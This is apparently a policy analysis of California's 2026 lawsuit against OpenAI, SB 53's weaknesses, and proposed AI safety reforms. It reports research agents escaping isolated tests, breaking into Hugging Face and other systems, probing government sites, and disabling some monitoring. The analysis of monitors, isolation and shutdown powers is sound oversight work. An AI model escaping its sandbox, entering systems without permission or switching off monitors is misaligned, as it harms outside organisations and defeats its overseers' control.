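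Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been transparent. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI told the state about the more than 80 losses of control, but the state says it has not given full details of them.

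### The unfair competition claim

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove because it doesn't depend on whether anyone could have predicted the agents' behaviour. The state would compare what OpenAI told the public about its tests with how it ran them. OpenAI has already acknowledged that it monitored research runs much less than it monitored the agents that write code for its staff. When the Attorney General brings the case, the state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statements or lost money. OpenAI could respond that its assurances were about released products, or that they described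 goals and not every experiment, so the outcome will depend on the exact wording of its statements.

To prove that the testing was unfair, the state will want to show that OpenAI should have seen the danger. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and KQED reported some evidence for this. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, said that while at the company they had worked on what would happen once models could hack through the systems around them. In April 2026, a researcher at Anthropic challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system, and the model did so and found a way to reach the wider internet. OpenAI can reply that nobody had seen hundreds of agents organise an attack on an outside company. How much that helps will depend, as in a negligence case, on how broadly the court describes the event.

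### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people, such as factory fumes spreading over a town. The state says that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the testing's social value.

OpenAI could object that the agents seriously damaged very few organisations and that most people noticed nothing. The state will probably point to the other incidents, which it says included attacks on widely used code databases and on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. A court would have to decide how far a risk of future attacks can count as a harm that the public already suffers.

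OpenAI could also argue that tests of hacking ability are valuable because they help defenders learn what to prepare for. But the state isn't asking the court to decide whether OpenAI should have tested at all. OpenAI would have learned nearly as much about its models from a properly isolated and monitored test, so the unsafe version mostly saved it time and money.

### Penalties and court orders

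The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times as high, but a court could find far more violations under the older law. The table shows what OpenAI's two named entities would owe together under three ways of counting violations.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
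| An agent that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| An action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |

A court might reject all three methods, and it could also count each misleading statement as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Johnson & Johnson had sent out a very large number of leaflets and other messages, while OpenAI may have made few statements about its research. Even $88 million would be less than half a percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which had already passed $20 billion in 2025.

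The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. NPR reports that it is seeking monetary damages too, but the complaint's title mentions only civil penalties and equitable relief, such as injunctions. The profits will be hard to calculate because OpenAI sold nothing in the July test. The state could try to show how much the company saved by not monitoring its research, or how much sooner it released a product as a result, but OpenAI could dispute either figure.

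An injunction could change OpenAI's conduct more than these payments. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The court would in effect impose a process rule on one firm. A firm that intentionally disobeys an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can owe up to $6,000 a day for each violation, or about $2.2 million a year. More importantly, a judge can hold the firm in contempt and call its executives to explain themselves, which is harder for a large company to treat as a business cost.

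The judge would have to write the order carefully. METR, the evaluation group, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop. If the order only required OpenAI to monitor its agents, the company could comply with a system that the agents could switch off, as some apparently did by October. A better order would require OpenAI to run the alarms and logs on machines that the agents cannot reach, and to give a named person the authority to stop a run. The company could do both, and an outside expert could check that it had.

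### Why California relied on older laws

The complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, and news accounts describe only those two claims. SB 53 does not appear on the title page or in the introduction. The state can still use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks almost any other law. In the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies included the safety framework, the same facts could amount to a breach of SB 53.

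The state had good reasons not to base its case on SB 53. Its emergency office had already concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. The rule on misleading statements would require the state to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk and overcome the defence for honest and reasonable mistakes. The duty to follow a framework would require it to find a sufficiently clear promise, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a firm would respond. SB 53 also allows only a penalty, while the older laws let a judge order changes.

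A criminal prosecution of OpenAI would probably have failed too. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told KQED that a foreign state that carried out the same intrusion would likely have broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he expected such a case to lead eventually to an indictment or sanctions. But that law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. OpenAI wanted its models to hack the test's targets, not Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent.

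General laws also have drawbacks. They gave OpenAI little advance guidance about how to isolate or monitor a test, so a judge will have to set the standard afterward. The suit came four months after the attack, and a final judgment could take years. OpenAI will release several more generations of models in that time. If the law specifically required monitoring, the state could act before an agent escaped, as soon as it found that a company was not monitoring a test.

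Bonta had another possible source of authority over OpenAI. In 2025 he approved its restructuring into a for-profit company in return for a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Shopifreaks, a trade newsletter, relays these details from a POLITICO report in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement could be easier to enforce than SB 53 if its terms are precise. But it binds only OpenAI, and a developer that never needed the state's approval would not have made these promises.

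Suing was also politically risky for the state. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. An official who sues either company puts some of the state's revenue at risk, or will at least hear colleagues say so. Bonta sued anyway, so a state's financial dependence on an industry doesn't always prevent enforcement. That dependence may still affect which remedies the state requests, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Bonta asked the court to stop OpenAI from training models altogether.

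### Other states and the federal government

OpenAI has a reasonable complaint that California sued only it, although other developers had similar incidents. But Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The attack on Hugging Face was also unusually large, and a prosecutor with limited staff will normally start with the strongest case. The suit will influence other developers only if they believe they could be sued too.

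A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded information from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that the company "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July. OpenAI had not released the model, which was a research model running inside the company. The mistake matters because laws that apply when a firm releases a model would not have prevented the attack. It also suggests that officials without technical staff find it hard to work out what happened.

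The FTC is investigating AI developers across the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack. If so, the attack did not cause the inquiry, though it may have widened it or made it more urgent.

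Like California, the FTC can use a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It usually can't fine a firm for a first violation. Instead, it typically negotiates an order that commits the firm to certain practices for many years, and it can seek penalties if the firm breaks the order. The FTC could achieve much the same as California's injunction, but for every developer it investigates. It may not want to do so under a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI.

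### What the developers changed

While the authorities investigated, the developers made several large changes that no regulator had ordered. OpenAI had already paused one unreleased model before it announced the attack on Hugging Face. KQED reports that, in a separate incident, this model had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

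OpenAI resumed quickly and began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. After an agent escaped from a training run on 20 September, the company announced a broader pause on training, tests and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

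OpenAI also promised better monitoring and more isolated test environments. In early October, the company reported that agents could disable some of its monitoring, so these changes had clear limits. But it found and published the problem itself, which it might not have done before July.

### Why they changed

The first pause seems to have had little to do with the law. OpenAI announced it in August, before California opened its investigation, and SB 53 did not require the company to stop anything or even report the attack. The European Commission had just gained the power to issue fines, which may have made OpenAI's lawyers more cautious, but the research exemption gave the company a plausible defence.

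OpenAI had its own practical reasons to pause, since its agents had attacked its systems as well as Hugging Face's. The second pause came within days of a new escape, which also suggests that concern inside the company was the immediate cause. The pauses set OpenAI back in its race with other developers, so they were probably not merely symbolic.

Publicity probably influenced what OpenAI disclosed more than whether it paused. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had records of it, so OpenAI would have looked much worse if someone else had identified the attacker first. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, one day after it found its link to the intrusion. Anthropic then searched its own logs and disclosed what it found. The later disclosures are harder to explain, since OpenAI could have kept some of those incidents private, at least for a time.

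Customers' needs are a better explanation for why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that gives an agent access to its files and passwords needs it to stay within its instructions. Astra did not do so reliably, which made it a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Releasing it would also have created legal risk, because OpenAI knew about the fault and anyone harmed by the model would have had strong evidence of negligence. Without internal documents, outsiders can't tell which of these reasons persuaded the company's leaders.

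The law's clearest effect was to help the state learn more. After Bonta began investigating, OpenAI told his office in response to a subpoena about more than 80 losses of control, when it had made only 27 public. The state still complains that it received few details.

Companies keep voluntary changes only while they have reason to. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models crossed certain limits. Competition is one likely reason. SB 53 may be another, because it made the promises in a safety framework legally binding, and so made it riskier to leave them in. Anthropic and OpenAI still paused some work in the summer of 2026, but they chose when to stop and restart.

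OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring the monitoring of models inside a firm, which would close one of the largest gaps in the law. The company had already decided to pay for such monitoring, so the requirement would add little to its own costs while making its competitors pay for monitoring too. OpenAI may also have been trying to influence a law that legislators were likely to tighten anyway.

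These motives don't make the proposal bad. If every developer has to monitor its research, a careful firm loses less by being careful. Legislators should pay more attention to the penalty for switching monitors off, because a developer that only wanted to look responsible could support a duty to monitor and then oppose any serious penalty for neglecting it.

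## Is a weakly enforced AI law better than no law?

Governor Gavin Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", a remark that Americans for Responsible Innovation used against the law. A law that does a little should still be better than no law, unless it makes legislators slower to pass a stronger one.

A simple calculation shows how much this delay matters. Suppose a strong law would prevent a share *s* of the harm that frontier AI would otherwise cause each year, and a weak law would prevent a smaller share *w*. Without the weak law, legislators would pass the strong one in *T* years. With it, they feel less urgency and take *D* years longer. The weak law does more good than harm only if

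*w(T + D) > sD*.

Suppose a weak law would prevent 5% of the harm, and that without it legislators would pass a strong law in three years that prevents 50%. The weak law is then worth having only if it delays the strong one by less than four months, or by even less if the harm grows each year. But a weak law that leads legislators to pass the strong one sooner is better than no law, even if it prevents little harm itself.

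### The case for a first step

Legislators who regulate a fast-changing technology early may entrench the wrong rules, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They defend California's SB 53 as a "critical first step" because it makes developers produce information that can guide later laws. Two of them, Singer and Phillips-Robins, had made a similar case in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), calling the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating" transparency.

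The approach's name, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Experts wrote the report after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded SB 53, and asked them for advice.

Several of the Carnegie report's contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, and two more have joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The report's argument therefore comes partly from people close to the companies and the regulator, although this doesn't make it wrong.

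So far, California has mostly trusted AI companies rather than checked what they report. The state learned about the summer's attacks from voluntary disclosures. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized, aggregated annual summaries of the incidents reported to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Because the law defines an incident so narrowly, the first summary may contain very little. The useful evidence SB 53 has produced is mainly about its own gaps, which officials discovered when they tried to apply it to a real attack.

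The claim that the law turns promises into duties has better support. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable. Anthropic argued that it would stop developers from quietly abandoning these commitments when competition intensified. Developers have changed their frameworks without saying so. SB 53 requires them to justify changes, and outsiders can check whether they did by comparing two documents, so the requirement may work even if the state rarely sues.

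A weak law can also give officials practice, but only if they handle cases. California's emergency office was still setting up its procedures seven months after SB 53 took effect. The European Commission has had more practice. By autumn 2026 it had sent companies more than 30 requests for information, on subjects from copyright to cybersecurity, according to *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report published by Boursorama.

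A published framework gives courts a standard for judging a firm's conduct, which could matter more than SB 53's small penalties. But applying that standard requires judges to examine what the firm did as well as what it wrote.

### How firms shape what a law means

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much of its meaning open. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal opportunity offices and setting up complaints procedures. Some of these measures changed how employers treated people, while others did little. Managers and lawyers came to see having such measures as compliance, and judges increasingly accepted them as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked.

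Edelman uses the term "legal endogeneity" to mean that the organisations a law regulates help to determine what it requires. This can lead to symbolic compliance even when nobody acts in bad faith. A personnel manager may sincerely believe that a complaints procedure protects employees, even if the employees are afraid to use it.

Judges can give such procedures legal weight. In two 1998 decisions, the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. An employee who had good reason to distrust the procedure might therefore lose for not using it.

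SB 53 is more exposed to this process than the Civil Rights Act was, because each developer writes the standard that the state enforces. OpenAI also interpreted its own ambiguous standard when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If most developers adopt similar frameworks, a judge with no other measure of reasonable care may treat common practice as sufficient. California's SB 813 lets courts look beyond an audit, but a judge who doesn't understand a model may be reluctant to overrule an expert's certificate.

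But a symbolic office can become useful. An employee responsible for a safety framework has a reason to ask why a team has ignored it, and a legal duty strengthens that employee's position against colleagues who want to release a model. The outcome probably depends on whether the company's leaders expect anyone outside the company to check compliance.

### Did binding frameworks become weaker?

SB 53 gives developers a motive to promise less, since a firm can break only the promises it makes. If this motive were strong, frameworks should have become vaguer after the law made them binding. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, provides some evidence. These four examples come from its coding guide:

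| What the developer changed | Did it disclose the change? | Was SB 53 in force? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI said that models made by adapting or compressing a less dangerous model would ordinarily need no additional safety measures | No, its list of 12 changes left this out | No |
| OpenAI allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones | Yes | No |
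| xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards | No | No |
| Anthropic removed its promises to pause development unilaterally | Yes, at length | Yes |

OpenAI and xAI loosened their frameworks in 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so California could not yet fine them for violating those frameworks. OpenAI's second change explicitly refers to competition, which is a likelier cause than SB 53.

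Anthropic dropped its promises from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect. The company had already said that this policy would remain voluntary and that it would comply with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Dropping the promises therefore doesn't seem to have been a way to escape the duty to follow a framework, though the ban on misleading statements could still have applied to them.

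None of this shows that SB 53 made a developer weaken its framework. But it suggests that developers could limit their legal risk more easily by making modest promises in the binding document and more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. The public could then mistake the voluntary promises for legal duties.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as dropping a promise. In another example from *Silent Revision*, a framework's promise that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary". A state could show that a firm had broken the original promise, but the new one would be nearly impossible to break.

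However, a company can weaken its public safety framework without weakening its safety work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some companies had made their commitments less specific or less strong without a clear justification. It cautions that a company might simplify its public framework while improving its internal procedures, or do the opposite. Researchers would need access to those procedures to tell which had happened.

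### False assurance

A weak law can do harm if people believe it protects them more than it does. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, told AFP that people could feel safe in Europe because of the safeguards in the AI Act. Yet Boursorama reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Europeans had to rely on a foreign company and government for information about one of the models they had most reason to worry about.

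Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's main architects, complained that the law doesn't cover research or testing and leaves people exposed to dangerous experiments. Regnier disagreed, saying the Commission could apply the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the European market. His reading is hard to reconcile with the research exemption, which has no such condition. Even if he is right, the Act would apply only after an agent had caused trouble outside the laboratory.

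So far, false assurance doesn't seem to have made the public complacent. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if these slow development. But it took a series of attacks to produce the current demand for reform in California, and people may have paid less attention to the gaps in SB 53 before then.

### Did SB 53 take the place of something stronger?

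SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that it would restrict all uses of frontier AI and didn't suit the pace of the technology, according to Lawfare. Its replacement, SB 53, became weaker as it passed through the Legislature. Amendments reduced its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General update key definitions by regulation, but under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to legislators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

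In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop proposals that included parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill and that California lost two years, as Pho reports. But SB 53 did not cause the veto, which came a year earlier. The realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law at all, and Newsom's agencies now have a statute to amend and an office that receives reports.

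The greater danger is that Congress could pass a law modelled on SB 53 that overrides stronger state laws. For this reason, Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 inadequate as a national standard. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's new proposals or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

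President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin warns that to win that many votes, supporters might have to weaken a bill until it was of little use. If they did, a federal law that let states pass stricter laws would be much safer than one that replaced state laws.

### Would regulation protect the largest developers?

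OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 and asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says stricter rules could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar point when it lobbied for fewer state rules, telling Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but that "early-stage teams often cannot".

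The objection applies much less to SB 53 as it stands. Few start-ups can afford to train a model large enough for the law to cover, and its penalties fall only on large developers. Writing a framework also costs very little compared with training a frontier model. A duty to monitor every research run would cost more, and OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

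Legislators can limit the advantage to large firms by basing duties on what a firm's agents can do and how many it runs. A start-up testing a few agents on an isolated computer would need much less monitoring than a company running tens of thousands. But exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake if they used equally dangerous models. Kimura himself accepts that a rule can protect incumbents and still be necessary.

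### Approval before training or release

Some campaigners think developers should have to show that an AI system is safe before they build it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence, usually taken to mean AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, 2026).

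Requiring approval avoids much of the difficulty of detecting and proving a breach, because the firm has to produce the evidence. The regulator can refuse or suspend permission without first winning a case, as California did with Cruise's driverless cars. However, requiring approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of it. The state would have had to require approval for the model's training or the test conditions.

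Aircraft certification shows how demanding such approval can be. *Attachez vos ceintures*, a newsletter from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, describes the 1,389-page European standard for large aircraft. Any failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight, or less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight on average.

Nobody could show by testing alone that an AI agent fails less than once in a billion runs. A thousand runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, and ruling out rates above one in a billion would take about three billion such runs. Aircraft engineers calculate risks this small from the known failure rates of parts and backup systems, rather than by flying for three billion hours, but a language model has no comparable parts.

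An official who approved a model on today's evidence could create more false assurance than SB 53 does, because the public would assume the state had checked the model. Supporters of a ban can answer that if nobody can show a system is safe, nobody should build it. That position is consistent, but a ban would need much stronger enforcement than any current AI law has, and in many countries. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei wants developers to slow down but argues that companies in democracies can't slow by more than America's lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull ahead.

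A regulator could more realistically approve the conditions under which a firm trains and tests its models. Before a firm ran agents with hacking skills, for example, inspectors could check that the test environment was isolated, the monitors ran on separate machines and staff could stop every copy of the agents. California would need a body with the expertise to do this. A ballot measure analysed by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) would create an AI Safety Commission with authority to regulate frontier companies.

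### The case against any frontier law

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 for making developers spend time and money "preparing for hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", the Los Angeles Times reported. The attacks of 2026 have weakened this objection, since agents escaped and broke into other companies. But the objection does identify a flaw, because SB 53 focuses so heavily on mass casualties and billion-dollar losses that it failed to cover a demonstrable harm when one occurred. That is a reason to widen the law's definition of an incident rather than go without a law, because a developer with no reporting duty would have been even less likely to tell the state.

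Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz saw some thoughtful provisions in SB 53. But The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the "biggest danger" was the precedent for states, rather than Congress, to lead on AI regulation. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark agreed that federal standards were essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but supported the law anyway. New York and Illinois have since followed California closely, so the patchwork is less troublesome than McCune feared, though he may prove right if each state now adopts its own auditing and shutdown rules.

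The Trump administration prefers to leave safety to the companies. Eunews reports that David Sacks, the White House science adviser, told developers they were free to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary. But competition discourages even a careful developer from slowing down alone. Amodei argues that regulation covering every American frontier company would work best, and that companies should coordinate voluntarily until it passes.

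### What reformers want now

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations from California's Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency office. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, instead of each company, set baseline safety standards, and that independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the proposals include a shorter reporting deadline and the option of having officials assign auditors.

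Three organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) have written an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's governments. Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They mostly want the European Commission to use powers it already has.

| Proposal | What it would repair |
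|---|---|
| **California** | |
| Report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours | Noticing a breach or danger |
| Protect contractors and former employees who report dangers | Noticing and proving a breach |
| Disclose the computing power used to automate AI research | Noticing a danger |
| Set baseline standards by law | Proving a breach, because the firm no longer writes the standard |
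| License auditors, perhaps assign them, and give regulators their unredacted findings | Noticing and proving a breach |
| Let officials order an emergency shutdown | Imposing a sanction quickly, and making it matter |
| Make developers demonstrate that they can shut models down | The developer's own power to intervene |
| Allow limits on AI that designs its successors | None of the steps; it would add a new restriction |
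| **Open letter to the European Council** | |
| Follow requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed | Imposing sanctions, and making them matter |
| Build the capacity to check firms' claims about computing power and test results | Proving a breach |
| Support an international Technology Stability Board | None directly; it could help countries coordinate |

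The auditing proposals most resemble the reforms that worked in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assigning auditors to developers would remove much of that pressure, but California has only been advised to consider it. The recommendations would also let the state revoke the licences of auditors who lacked independence or technical skill.

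The shutdown power has attracted the most attention. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. A shutdown order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

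The power to order a shutdown would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Officials could have used the power in late July, when OpenAI was still finding versions of the model to shut down, but they would have depended on the company to find every copy. The duty to demonstrate a working shutdown may therefore prove more useful than the power to order one.

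CalMatters' list does not include raising SB 53's $1 million penalty cap. Better audits and wider reporting would make a penalty more likely, but even a guaranteed $1 million fine would do little to deter a large developer. If the Legislature does not raise the cap, most of the pressure will have to come from shutdown orders, auditors' findings and lawsuits.

California's proposals have no force until legislators pass them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January. The European Commission can act sooner, because the AI Act already allows it to evaluate models, fine developers and restrict sales. It would still need technical staff to check what developers tell it. The letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on firms' own declarations, so a developer could avoid those duties by understating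 its computing power if nobody checked.
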